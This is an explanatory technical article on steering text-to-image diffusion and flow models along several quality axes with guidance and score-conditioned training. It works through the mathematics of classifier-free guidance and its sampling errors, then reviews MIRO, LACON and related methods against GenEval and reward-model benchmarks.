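# Steering text-to-image models along several quality axes without an external reward model at generation time

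## What does it mean to steer an image generator along several quality axes?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most current generators are diffusion models or flow models, two closely related designs that turn random noise into an image over many small steps. Steering a generator means changing those steps to improve the image in some chosen respect, such as making it more attractive, closer to the prompt, more like a photograph, or less likely to show something unsafe. Each of these respects is a quality axis. Steering along several axes also requires choosing a balance between them, because improving an image on one axis often makes it worse on another.

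Tuning a generator for one quality can make others much worse. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models*, compared tuned versions of Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available generator, on 500 prompts. A version tuned on people's choices between images raised the average score for predicted human preference from 22.11 to 22.41, but its safety score fell from 0.958 to 0.932. Another version, tuned for safety, raised the safety score to 0.990, but its score for photographic realism fell from 3.50 to 0.23 because its pictures looked more like anime. Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026), in *MIRO*, found a similar trade-off when they trained a small generator with a visual appeal score as its only quality signal. It scored higher than their baseline on appeal (6.65 against 5.18) but lower on a test of whether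 the requested objects appear correctly (33 against 52).

Ordinary tuning fixes the balance between quality axes once, for every user and every prompt. Some newer methods instead set it when someone requests an image, and steer using the generators' own predictions.

### How noise becomes an image

Training starts from real pictures with captions. The procedure mixes each picture x with random noise ε in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

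z = (1 − t)x + tε

The mixture z is the clean picture at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The network takes z, t and the caption and predicts ε − x, the noise minus the picture. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022) introduced this method, called flow matching, which Dufour and colleagues use.

Many different pictures could have produced the same noisy mixture, so no network can predict ε − x correctly every time. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the velocity, which is the mean of ε − x over all those pictures, each weighted by its probability. Near t = 1, almost any picture that fits the caption is still possible, so the velocity reflects a blurred average of them all. As t falls, fewer pictures remain possible, which is why layout and large shapes appear first and fine detail last.

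To make an image, the sampler (the program that runs the steps) starts with pure noise and uses the network to compute the velocity. The velocity points from picture towards noise, so the sampler moves z a short distance the opposite way, lowers t by a matching amount and runs the network again. With twenty equal steps, each step subtracts one twentieth of the current velocity from z. *Value Flows* (2025) gives this stepping rule, Euler's method, as the standard way to run a flow model. In many systems, z is a compressed code of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

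Diffusion models differ mainly in bookkeeping. The network usually predicts the noise ε, and the sampler may either follow a fixed path, as in the method known as DDIM, or add a little fresh noise at every step, as in DDPM. Up to a scaling factor, the noise prediction is an estimate of the score field, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images. The score field gives the direction in which a small change to z would make it more probable. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, treat the noise, score and velocity descriptions as views of one process that carries noise to data. (The "score" in score field is a term from statistics and has nothing to do with quality scores.)

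The conversion between the two kinds of prediction matters for what follows. For the mixture above, with p(z) the probability density of noisy images at level t, the identity proved in *Intrinsic Distribution Matching* (2026) can take this form:

velocity = −(z + t ∇log p(z)) / (1 − t)

If a network predicts the velocity at the same z under two conditions, subtracting one prediction from the other cancels the z terms. The difference between the two velocities is then the difference between the two score fields times −t/(1 − t). A steering method that subtracts score fields therefore also works for flow models without change.

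### The usual axes and the usual yardsticks

Researchers measure most quality axes with reward models, which are separate networks that take an image, usually with its prompt, and return a number. Five reward models appear throughout this literature.

| Reward model | What the number estimates |
|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | Visual appeal, from the image alone |
| CLIP score | Match between image and text, from a network that learned to pair pictures with captions |
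| PickScore | Which image a user would pick for a prompt, learned from choices in the Pick-a-Pic collection |
| HPSv2 | Which image people would prefer for a prompt, learned from a different collection of comparisons |
| ImageReward | Human preference together with faithfulness to the prompt, learned from human ratings and rankings |

Quality axes are distinct from the reward models that score them. The aesthetic score is one attempt to measure visual appeal, while PickScore and HPSv2 respond to both appearance and prompt match, so each covers more than one axis.

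Most tests use three sets of prompts. GenEval consists of short prompts about objects, and an object detector checks the generated images on six sub-tests: a single object, two objects, counting, colours, position, and whether each colour belongs to the right object. PartiPrompts is a broad collection of written prompts with no scoring rule, so researchers score the images with reward models. Pick-a-Pic contains prompts from real users, along with pairs of images and the user's choice between them. Researchers train on its second version, which has about a million pairs, and test on a held-out part.

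### Guidance, and the classifier inside the generator

The basic tool for steering is guidance, which pushes every generation step along the difference between two predictions. It originally relied on a separate network. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol trained a classifier to recognise what a noisy image was turning into, and added its gradient to each step to move the image towards the wanted class. Ho and Salimans (2022) raised two objections to this method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. The classifier must be trained on noisy images, so an existing one generally can't be used. Following its gradient also resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image until a classifier gives the desired answer, so it may raise classifier-based quality measures without improving the picture.

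Their replacement uses only the generator. During training they removed the condition (a class label in their experiments, a caption in a text-to-image model) from some examples at random, so that one network learned to predict both with and without it. During sampling they took the difference between the two predictions and pushed the image along it. OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all used this method, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that moderate guidance lowered the Fréchet distance of DiT-XL/2, which generates images from class labels, from 9.62 to 2.27. This distance measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, and lower is better.

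Nothing in the method requires the contrast to be between a prompt and no prompt. Suppose that a generator has learned to take a quality label as well, with H for high and L for low. Write c for the prompt and z for the noisy image at some step. Bayes' rule says that

p(z | c, H) = p(H | z, c) p(z | c) / p(H | c)

and the same holds with L in place of H. Dividing one equation by the other removes p(z | c):

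p(z | c, H) / p(z | c, L) = [p(H | z, c) / p(L | z, c)] × [p(L | c) / p(H | c)]

The last bracket compares how common low and high images are for this prompt. It does not depend on z, so it disappears when one takes logarithms and then the gradient with respect to z:

∇log p(z | c, H) − ∇log p(z | c, L) = ∇log [p(H | z, c) / p(L | z, c)]

The left side is the difference between two score fields, which the generator supplies if it runs twice with different labels. The right side is the gradient of a log-odds ratio, the direction in which the odds that the image is "high" rather than "low" rise fastest. A quality classifier would give exactly that direction. The generator therefore contains its own classifier, and subtracting the two scores gives that classifier's gradient.

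The guided prediction starts from the one for "high" and adds w times the difference:

guided = (1 + w) × prediction for H − w × prediction for L

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the generator uses only the high-quality prediction, and larger values push the result further away from the low-quality one. (Some authors write the scale as ω = 1 + w, so ω = 1 means no extra push.) Each step needs two predictions, which roughly doubles the computation unless the system was already using guidance for the prompt.

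The derivation assumes perfect predictions, which trained networks do not make. Ho and Salimans pointed out that an unconstrained network's output need not be the gradient of any function, and when it is not, no classifier corresponds to the difference between the two predictions. They also noted that classifiers derived from a generator by Bayes' rule tend to be worse than classifiers trained directly, so the usefulness of the signal was an empirical finding. When the two predictions come from separately trained networks, the ratio of their densities is still a likelihood ratio, but *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) observes that it is a true class probability only if the two are consistent with each other under Bayes' rule.

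### A worked case in one dimension

The behaviour of guidance is easiest to see when an "image" is a single number. Let high-quality images follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, written N(1,1), and let low-quality images follow N(−1,1). The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 2x

If the two groups are the same size, the odds that an image at x belongs to the high group are therefore e^(2x). These odds are about 7 to 1 at x = 1, the centre of the high group, and about 400 to 1 at x = 3.

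Guidance is meant to sample from the high distribution multiplied by (high/low) to the power w, which is called tilting. Here the tilt multiplies N(1,1) by e to the power 2wx, and completing the square gives N(1 + 2w, 1). Each unit of w raises the mean by 2 and leaves the spread unchanged. At w = 1 the mean is 3, so half of the guided samples land above 3, where only about 2 per cent of the real high-quality images lie.

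This overshoot happens because the formula pushes up the log-odds, which rise without limit as x grows instead of peaking at the centre of the high group. With mild guidance that can be useful, since the user may want images that are unmistakably good. But training data are sparse far beyond the centre, so the network's predictions are less reliable there. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) summarises an earlier analysis of one-dimensional cases by Chidambaram and colleagues, in which strong guidance drove samples to the edge of the wanted group, where even a small prediction error could carry them outside the real data. In full-size generators, the familiar symptoms are oversaturated colours and images that all look alike, both of which *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) attributes to large guidance scales.

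Guidance can improve images on average while making some of them worse. In simulations with mixtures of normal distributions and with a pre-trained image generator, *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) found that guidance makes some samples look less like the wanted class to a classifier. The average it improves is that of one divided by the classifier's probability for the class, which guidance lowers. Someone who turns up a control and compares two versions of one picture may well find that the picture got worse.

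### From one contrast to several

With several quality axes there is one contrast for each, and the generator adds them up. Lu and colleagues write the general form. An anchor distribution keeps the images natural, and each axis i contributes a favoured distribution, an unfavoured one and its own scale:

target = anchor × (favoured₁ / unfavoured₁)^w₁ × (favoured₂ / unfavoured₂)^w₂ × …

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient turns this into the anchor's prediction plus a weighted sum of differences. A user can raise one scale, lower another, or make one negative to push the image the other way. The logarithm of each ratio acts as an implicit reward, determined by the probabilities that two generators give to the same image. *On the Collapse of Generative Paths* (2025) shows that this is close to steering with a reward model, which multiplies the base distribution by the exponential of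 the reward. Both methods use products of densities raised to powers, but they differ in where the extra factor comes from.

Methods differ in how they obtain the two sides of a contrast. Dufour and colleagues train a generator to accept a score vector, a list of quality levels with one entry per axis, and contrast the highest levels with the lowest. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, instead use an outcome vector, which lists whether an image wins, ties or loses against another on each axis, and contrast "win" with "lose". Lu and colleagues contrast whole generators already tuned in different directions, such as a photorealistic model and an anime one, so they need no special input.

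Guiding an image with a contrast changes every property in which the two sides of the contrast differ, whatever the contrast's source. Suppose that an image is now a pair of numbers, appeal and brightness, and that the attractive images in the training data also tend to be brighter. Let the high group have its mean at (1, 0.5) and the low group at (−1, −0.5), with variance 1 in each direction and no correlation within either group. The log-ratio is 2 × appeal + brightness, and guidance with w = 1 moves the mean from (1, 0.5) to (3, 1.5), which raises brightness even though the user asked only for appeal. Dufour and colleagues likewise note that in their own method, the log-odds split into a separate term for each reward only if the rewards are conditionally independent.

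### Why guided sampling is only approximate

So far the tilt has applied to finished images, but a sampler works on noisy ones. At each noise level, it needs the score field of the tilted distribution with that much noise added. The generator cannot supply this. It provides separate score fields for the high and low images after noise has been added to each, and guidance combines those fields. The correct order would be to combine the two distributions first and then add noise to the result.

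In the first worked case, adding noise before or after combining the two groups gives the same result. With noise of variance s, the groups become N(1, 1 + s) and N(−1, 1 + s), which combine to give N(1 + 2w, 1 + s). Adding the noise to N(1 + 2w, 1) gives the same distribution. This agreement depends on the two groups having the same variance.

Let the high images follow N(0,1) and the low images N(0,4), so that quality now means being close to the centre, and set w = 1. For normal distributions with the same mean, the combination rule applies to one over the variance:

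- Combining first gives 2 × 1 − 1/4 = 1.75, a variance of 0.57. Adding noise of variance 1 brings it to 1.57, the correct value.
- Adding the noise first turns the two groups into N(0,2) and N(0,5). Combining them gives 2 × 1/2 − 1/5 = 0.8, a variance of 1.25.

A guided sampler at this noise level behaves as if the target had variance 1.25 and pulls too hard towards the centre. The errors from successive noise levels then add up. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) solves cases of this kind exactly, and its method applies here too. Guidance is supposed to produce a tilted distribution with variance 0.57. Even with perfect predictions and infinitely small steps, the deterministic sampler gives a variance of 0.25 and the sampler that adds fresh noise gives 0.44. Both sets of images are less varied than intended, and the two samplers produce different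 distributions, although they would produce the same one without guidance. In one of the paper's examples, the gap between the samplers grows exponentially with the guidance scale.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, showed that the deterministic sampler returns exactly the tilted distribution multiplied by a penalty. The penalty for a finished image is computed by following its path back through the noise levels and accumulating the squared difference between the two score fields. Images whose paths cross regions where the fields differ strongly become rarer. When the difference is the same everywhere, as with N(1,1) and N(−1,1), every image receives the same penalty, so it has no effect. In the second case, the difference grows with distance from the centre. The penalty adds 2.25 to the 1.75 above, which makes 4, and 1/4 is the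 0.25 that the sampler returns.

*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) derives the problem another way. A noisy image could become many different clean ones. The correct tilt raises each clean image's probability of being "high" to a power and then averages the results, while guidance averages the probabilities first and then raises the average to the power. For example, a noisy image might be equally likely to become a picture with a 0.9 chance of counting as high quality or one with a 0.1 chance. With a power of 2, the correct weight is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, but guidance uses 0.5² = 0.25, so it undervalues noisy images that could still turn out very well.

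Lu and colleagues state that, for any number of contrasts, sampling with summed differences is not guaranteed to return the target distribution, even if every component is exact. This is because adding noise is a convolution with a normal distribution, and convolution does not commute with products or ratios of densities. Correction steps can reduce the mismatch, but Lu and colleagues leave them for later work and rely on experiments to show that the uncorrected sampler is good enough. Dufour and colleagues are less careful when they present as a theorem that their guidance formula "corresponds to sampling from a reward-tilted distribution". This claim is right about the direction of the push at each noise level but fails in general for the finished images, as the example with unequal spreads shows.

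A given guidance scale w does not correspond to a fixed strength of effect. Doubling w does not double the log-odds of a good image, and the same setting can act more strongly or weakly with a different sampler, so the scale is best calibrated by looking at the results. Departing from the tilted distribution does not necessarily make guided images bad, since nobody has established that this distribution is ideal.

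### What "without an external reward model" means

Jang and colleagues claim to offer control at generation time "without additional training or external reward models". This is accurate in the narrow sense that only the generator and its own components run while the image is being made, and the steering comes from a difference between predictions. External reward guidance instead runs a reward model during sampling, which must score an image that is still partly noise.

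Both methods still used reward models earlier, to label the training data. Jang and colleagues started from Pick-a-Pic, where each pair of images comes with one human choice, and added four more labels per pair by running the LAION aesthetic predictor, CLIP, HPSv2 and PickScore on both images. Four of the five entries in their outcome vector thus come from reward models. Dufour and colleagues ran seven reward models over 16 million images before training. In both cases the generator learned to reproduce the reward models' distinctions between images, so it no longer needed those models at generation time.

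The approach of Lu and colleagues is more mixed, because it depends on how other people tuned each generator. A contrast may involve a model tuned on human choices or on examples selected by a scoring rule, or it may involve no reward model at any stage. To suppress the style of Studio Ghibli films or van Gogh's paintings, they subtracted the prediction of a publicly shared model that imitates it.

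A reward model can also be used after generation, to choose among finished images. Dufour and colleagues report results in which their generator made 128 images for each prompt and a reward model picked the best. With ImageReward choosing, the GenEval score rose from 68 for a single image to 75. Sampling did not involve a reward model, but a user who wants that result has to generate all 128 images and run a reward model on them. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how well the generator's own signals can steer it. Better evidence is that the same generator also scored 75 without selection when its setting for visual appeal was lowered.

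Removing the reward model from sampling saves computation and avoids having to score half-finished images, but the reward model's biases can still affect the result. If the aesthetic predictor gives higher scores to a certain kind of lighting, a generator that learned "high appeal" from its labels will tend to produce that lighting too. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the labelling models limits how well their generator can match what people want.

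## How can a generator be trained to take quality scores as an input?

A generator can learn what quality scores mean the way it learns what words mean, from labelled examples. The developer scores every training image, gives the generator the scores along with the caption, and trains it as usual. At generation time, the user supplies the scores the new image should have. Poor images stay in the training set to show the generator what low scores look like, whereas developers normally delete them before training. *LACON* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that the makers of Hunyuan-Image discarded over 55 per cent of their raw data.

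The most detailed work on several scores at once is MIRO, by Dufour and colleagues, which uses seven.

### Where the idea came from

The approach began in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act in ways that earn rewards. In upside-down reinforcement learning (2019) and the Decision Transformer (2021), the program trains on records of past behaviour, each labelled with the total reward it earned. After training, it takes a high target total as input and imitates behaviour that earned that much.

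Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) developed a theory of the same idea for diffusion models in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*. They fitted a reward model to a small labelled set, used it to label a much larger set, and trained a diffusion model with the label as an input. They then studied the gap between the score a user requests and the average score of the resulting images. Requesting a higher score pushes the generator more strongly towards high-scoring images, but also takes it further from its training data, where its predictions are less reliable. Requesting a score beyond those in the data can therefore lower the average score of the images.

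Nicolas Dufour and colleagues (2024) trained coherence-aware diffusion, a text-to-image model, with a single score for how well each image matched its caption. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reward as Condition for Instruction-Based Image Editing*, used three scores to train a model that edits photographs on request. GPT-4o rated 20,000 training edits from 0 to 5 for following the instruction, preserving everything else and general quality, and added written criticism. When the researchers lowered all three requested scores from 5 to 0, the share of edits that GPT-4o judged to follow the instruction fell from 63 to 54 per cent, and the share it judged to preserve the rest of the picture fell from 58 to 30 per cent. The requested scores clearly had an effect, but a request for 5 did not always produce an edit that earned 5, and GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the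 results. Ten human annotators preferred the edits of a score-trained model to those of its predecessor on all three axes, but they did not test whether changing the requested scores had the intended effect.

### Scoring and sorting 16 million images

MIRO's training set combines CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images, with LAION Aesthetics 6+, for a total of 16 million image-caption pairs. MIRO keeps all of these images, but an earlier filter for visual appeal had already removed many unattractive ones from LAION Aesthetics 6+.

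Dufour and colleagues scored these images with seven reward models: the aesthetic score, PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, a version of CLIP that accepts long captions, VQAScore and SciScore. VQAScore uses a vision-language model to check whether an image shows what its caption describes, and SciScore estimates scientific accuracy.

The reward models' raw scores are on different scales. An ordinary aesthetic score is around 5, while PickScore values in this work are around 0.21. The researchers therefore scored a sample of the images with each reward model, sorted them by score and split them into groups of equal size. An image's level on an axis is the number of the group it falls into. With ten groups, the highest level would mean the top tenth of the training images.

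A level is thus a rank within one collection, so the same level would mean something else with different data. Ranking also removes the difference between an image that barely enters the top group and the best one in it. A user cannot ask for anything above the top group, which avoids the most extreme of the requests that worried Yuan and colleagues.

Unusual combinations of scores are still a problem. Ten levels on seven axes would allow ten million score vectors. If the axes were independent, only one or two of the 16 million images would reach the top level on all seven. Real scores are correlated, so the number is higher, but many of the vectors a user could request would have few examples or none. The network has to generalise to those from nearby vectors.

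### Training and sampling

The network receives each level as a token, the same unit it uses for text. Sine and cosine waves of different frequencies encode the level as a vector, as they often encode a word's position in a transformer. Another layer converts this vector to the size of a text token. The seven score tokens are then combined with the caption's tokens, so the network can use the scores through the same attention mechanism as the words.

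Training uses the flow-matching loss with the score vector s as one more input:

loss = average of ‖v(z, t, c, s) − (ε − x)‖²

Here v is the network's predicted velocity, and the other symbols are as before. The best possible prediction is still the mean of ε − x, now over pictures that also match the scores. The loss doesn't favour high scores, so a dull photograph with a low score contributes as much as a beautiful one with a high score.

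Reinforcement learning for image generators typically has two goals, to raise the reward and to stay close to the original model, and a coefficient β sets the balance between them during training. MIRO has a single training goal and lets the user choose how strongly to steer toward high rewards at generation time. The network has 0.36 billion parameters and generates images 256 pixels wide. It trained for 500,000 steps in batches of 1,024 images, or about 32 passes through the data.

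To make an image, the sampler runs the network with a wanted score vector s⁺ and an unwanted one s⁻, and combines the results:

guided velocity = (1 + w) v(z, t, c, s⁺) − w v(z, t, c, s⁻)

By default, s⁺ has the top level on every axis and s⁻ has the bottom level. Unlike in ordinary guidance, both predictions use the caption, so the extra push towards the prompt comes only from scores that reflect prompt match. Dufour and colleagues found that a guidance scale of about 5 to 7 gave the best results and that higher values gave oversaturated images.

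### Raising one score at a time

A user who wants to push along one axis sets s⁻ equal to s⁺ everywhere except on that axis, where s⁻ takes the bottom level. Call the axis j, and let "rest" mean that the other six scores are at the top. The rules of probability give

p(top on j, rest | z, c) = p(top on j | rest, z, c) × p(rest | z, c)

and the same equation holds for "bottom on j". Dividing one by the other removes the last factor:

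p(s⁺ | z, c) / p(s⁻ | z, c) = p(top on j | rest, z, c) / p(bottom on j | rest, z, c)

Guidance then raises the odds that the image is good on axis j, given that it is excellent on the other six. This holds even when the axes are correlated.

In a simple case, the subtraction removes the direction of any axis whose score is the same on both sides. Let a be +1 for high appeal and −1 for low, and let m be the same for prompt match. Suppose that images with labels a and m follow a normal distribution with mean a·g + m·h and variance 1 in each direction, where g and h are fixed directions in the space of images. The gradient of the log-ratio of two such distributions is the difference between their means. Contrasting high scores on both axes with low scores on both gives 2g + 2h. Keeping prompt match high on both sides cancels h and leaves 2g. Brightness can still change along with appeal, as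 in the earlier example, because the score vector has no entry that holds it fixed.

The unwanted side of the contrast is the weak point, because isolating appeal requires the network to predict images with top scores from PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward but a bottom score for appeal. Few such images exist, since these scores tend to rise and fall together.

Dufour and colleagues also blend two axes. They keep s⁺ at 1, the top level, on both axes and set s⁻ to r on the first and 1 − r on the second, where 0 is the bottom level. As r rises from 0 to 1, guidance shifts from pushing only along the first axis to pushing only along the second, with a mix in between. Their evidence for the single-axis and two-axis controls is sample images.

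### Guidance acts early

The theory behind MIRO contains a mistake that affects when guidance acts, though not the direction in which it pushes. Dufour and colleagues equate the score field with −v/(1 − t), which does not fit their own rule for adding noise. That rule is z = (1 − t)x + tε, so the picture x equals (z − tε)/(1 − t), and therefore

ε − x = (ε − z) / (1 − t)

The velocity is the mean of this quantity over the possible pictures, and the score field is minus the mean of ε divided by t. Substituting one into the other gives the conversion in the previous section, from which it follows that

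v(z, t, c, s⁺) − v(z, t, c, s⁻) = −[t / (1 − t)] × gradient of the log-odds

The published conversion has −(1 − t) in place of −t/(1 − t). Both factors are negative, and the sampler moves against the velocity, so with either factor it moves in a direction that makes high scores more likely. The guidance formula also still holds, because its weights, 1 + w and −w, add up to one and so leave unchanged the term in z that the published conversion omits.

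However, the timing is reversed. The researchers conclude from their factor that guidance has almost no effect on pure noise and the greatest effect on nearly finished images. They present this as an automatic schedule that needs no tuning.

| Noise level t | Published factor, 1 − t | Correct factor, t/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (nearly all noise) | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 (nearly finished) | 0.9 | 0.11 |

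The gradient of the log-odds also changes with t, so the factor alone does not determine how the effect of guidance varies with t. At t = 1 the noise contains no information about the picture, so each velocity is the noise minus the average picture with the given scores, and the two velocities differ by the difference between the average good picture and the average bad one. At t = 0 the picture is already fixed, so the two velocities are the same and guidance has no effect. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with high-quality images following N(1,1) and low-quality ones N(−1,1), the velocities differ by 2 at t = 1, 2.2 at t = 0.9, 2 at t = 0.5 and 0.24 at t = 0.1.

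Most of the steering therefore happens while the layout and large shapes are forming. Raising the visual appeal score is more likely to change the composition, and perhaps the subject's pose, than to improve the finish of the same picture.

In the same appendix, Dufour and colleagues also argue that correlations between the scores hardly matter. They show, for one standard model of correlated variables, that the correlation terms cancel if the top and bottom levels are equally extreme. Equal-sized groups ensure this across the whole training set, but the proof needs it for every noisy image and caption separately. A half-finished image that is turning out well is closer to the top level than to the bottom one, so the two levels are not equally extreme for that image.

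Their formula for the effective number of independent axes is more useful. It divides the squared sum of the eigenvalues of the scores' covariance matrix by the sum of their squares. If seven scores each had a variance of 1 and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, one eigenvalue would be 4 and the other six would be 0.5. The result would be 49/17.5, or 2.8, so the seven controls would offer fewer than three independent choices. The researchers infer from MIRO's good results that its scores are diverse enough.

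### What happens to variety

Dufour and colleagues also state a theorem that MIRO preserves the diversity of its training data. If the network has learned perfectly, the user samples score vectors at random from their training distribution for a given caption, and the sampler uses no guidance, then the generated images have the same distribution as the training images for that caption. This follows from the law of total probability and would be true of any perfect generator with an additional input.

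Users instead set the scores to their maximum and turn on guidance. The theorem does not cover guided sampling, and its last part states that top-scoring images vary less than bottom-scoring ones, assuming that good images resemble one another while bad ones fail in many ways.

Guidance can narrow the results further. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the original model targets the original distribution multiplied by e^(reward/β). Guided MIRO targets a distribution of the same form, with the log-odds in place of the reward and w in place of 1/β. The MIRO paper uses this form to argue that reinforcement learning collapses onto a few images as β shrinks, and it notes elsewhere that as w grows, MIRO's target concentrates where the log-odds are highest.

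The toy example shows how MIRO differs from reinforcement learning more clearly than the theorem does. The data form several separate clusters, and the reward favours the first. A generator tuned with strong reinforcement learning produces only the first cluster, and so does MIRO when the user requests the top score. But MIRO takes the requested score as an input, which the tuned generator lacks, so the user can lower it to get the other clusters back without retraining.

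Reinforcement learning of this kind does not always reduce variety. Suppose a generator makes two kinds of image in a ratio of 90 to 10, and the reward makes the rarer kind nine times as likely relative to the other. The new ratio is 50 to 50, which is more varied. Strong optimisation still risks collapse. The published results for MIRO cover prompt match and predicted preference but include no direct measure of variety.

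### How much the scores improved the images

Dufour and colleagues mainly compared their model with a baseline of the same size, trained on the same images without scores. They made this comparison twice, once with the original web captions and once with half of the captions replaced by detailed descriptions from another AI model. The numbers are GenEval percentages, and FLUX-dev is an openly available generator with 12 billion parameters.

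| GenEval sub-test | Baseline, web captions | MIRO, web captions | Baseline, half synthetic | MIRO, half synthetic | FLUX-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 94 | 92 | 93 | 97 | 99 |
| Two objects | 55 | 68 | 59 | 73 | 81 |
| Position | 18 | 19 | 30 | 46 | 20 |
| Counting | 49 | 55 | 44 | 61 | 79 |
| Colours | 68 | 69 | 74 | 77 | 74 |
| Colour on the right object | 29 | 38 | 43 | 52 | 47 |
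| **Overall** | **52** | **57** | **57** | **68** | **67** |

Score inputs raised the overall GenEval result by 5 points with web captions and by 11 with the mixed captions. This is better evidence than a rise in the scores used for labelling, because GenEval's object detector was not among the seven reward models. With web captions, the gains came mostly from prompts with two objects and from attaching colours to the right objects.

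MIRO's lead over FLUX-dev depends on the position sub-test, where MIRO scored 46 and FLUX-dev scored 20. On the other five sub-tests, FLUX-dev averaged 76 and MIRO 72. When each system made one image per prompt, FLUX-dev also scored higher on PartiPrompts with all four reward models in the comparison, including 6.56 against 6.28 for visual appeal. MIRO's record preference scores came from making 128 images and keeping the best.

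MIRO uses 4.16 trillion arithmetic operations (4.16 TFLOPs) to generate an image, while FLUX-dev uses 1,540 trillion, hence the widely advertised figure of 370 times less computation. The paper's introduction describes this as a saving in training, but both numbers measure the computation needed to generate an image. The project page by Dufour and colleagues correctly describes it as a saving in inference. Part of the saving probably reflects picture size, since people normally use FLUX-dev for images much larger than MIRO's 256 pixels.

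MIRO reached the baseline's final aesthetic score in one nineteenth of the training steps. It was 6.2 times faster on HPSv2, 3.5 times on PickScore and 3.3 times on ImageReward. These comparisons favour MIRO in one respect. It generates images with top scores set as inputs, while the baseline imitates its whole training collection, so even a perfect baseline would produce images of mixed appeal. A score-trained network can therefore overtake the baseline once it has roughly learned what attractive images have in common, well before it is any better at generating images overall.

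Sample images suggest that this doesn't account for all of the acceleration. For a prompt about a tiger in a tuxedo, MIRO produced a sound composition after 50,000 training steps, while the baseline needed 200,000. For a panda dressed as a mad scientist, the baseline produced no recognisable panda until step 400,000. A few chosen prompts can't establish how much faster MIRO trains in general, and neither can the 19-fold figure, which comes from the axis with the largest gain.

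### How to encode the scores, and when to add them

Dufour and colleagues also tried two alternatives to MIRO's standard equal-sized groups. One used groups that cover equal ranges of the score, and the other used 64 equal-sized groups with the top eight divided again. The finer version raised the aesthetic score from 6.28 to 6.40 but lowered GenEval from 57 to 54. Equal ranges left GenEval at 57, with a slightly higher aesthetic score and a lower ImageReward score (0.98 against 1.06). They scored 26 per cent on position, against 19 for standard MIRO in the paper's tables. The paper's text gives 12.2 for standard MIRO, but only 19 is consistent with the overall average of 57, so the choice of groups seems to matter less than the text suggests.

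Liang and colleagues found a clearer benefit from dropping hard boundaries. With ordinary groups, aesthetic scores of 5.99 and 6.01 may fall on different sides of a boundary and give the network unrelated inputs. Their LACON method places fixed anchor points along the scale, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, and learns a vector for each. An image's input is a weighted average of these vectors. Before normalisation, the weight of an anchor at p for an image with score s is

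exp(−(s − p)² / 2σ²)

where σ is half the distance between anchors. An image with a score of 6.0 takes about 49 per cent of its input from the anchor at 5.5 and as much from the one at 6.5. At 6.5 it takes 79 per cent from that anchor and about 11 per cent from each neighbour. On a generator with 1.6 billion parameters, this scheme reached 71.6 on GenEval, against 69.8 for separate groups with the same number of learned vectors.

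Developers who already have a trained generator do not need to start again. Dufour and colleagues trained the baseline without quality scores for 450,000 steps, then added them for the last 50,000. The resulting model reached 56 on GenEval, one point below full MIRO, and 6.22 on aesthetics, against MIRO's 6.28. The gap was larger on ImageReward, where it reached 0.88 against MIRO's 1.06, but the baseline reached only 0.52. Using quality scores for a tenth of the training thus produced most of the improvement. This weakens the case for using them from the first step, but it makes the method much more practical for large models that were expensive to train.

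### Larger and released models

MIRO's baseline was trained on every image, with no information about which were good. A developer would more likely have removed the bad ones, so a fair test has to include filtering. Liang and colleagues ran that test on 110 million unfiltered images. They labelled each image with an aesthetic score, the probability of a watermark, sharpness, visual information (entropy) and brightness. They then trained versions of the 1.6-billion-parameter generator Sana on different selections of these images, for the same number of steps. The last column gives the Fréchet distance from MJHQ-30K, a set of 30,000 images made by the generator Midjourney (lower is better).

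| Training data and method | GenEval | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest filter, about 5% of images | 58.3 | 14.0 |
| Best filter, about 65% of images | 68.0 | 13.1 |
| All images, no scores | 67.0 | 13.5 |
| All images, no scores, with a negative prompt | 67.1 | 13.5 |
| All images with scores | 70.9 | 12.0 |
| All images with scores, separate guidance for each | 71.6 | 11.2 |

Score inputs beat the best filter by about 3 points. They also beat the negative prompt, a list of unwanted features such as "ugly" and "watermark". The negative prompt barely helped a network trained without quality labels. The strict filter did worst, perhaps because it left only about 5.5 million images, which the training run repeated more than fifty times.

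The formula in the last row differs from MIRO's. It starts with ordinary guidance for the caption and adds one difference per quality axis, each with its own scale. Each difference is between a prediction with only that score set high and one with all scores at a base setting. Users can therefore adjust the guidance strength on each of the five axes separately, but each step takes seven network runs instead of the simpler version's two. GenEval rose by 0.7 points, so the simpler version is the better choice unless someone needs the separate controls.

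Training with quality scores as an input also helps beyond diffusion and flow models. Liang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a language model, to produce images as a sequence of tokens. Its GenEval result was 66.4 with the best filter and 69.7 with scores as an input, or 70.3 with scores and separate guidance.

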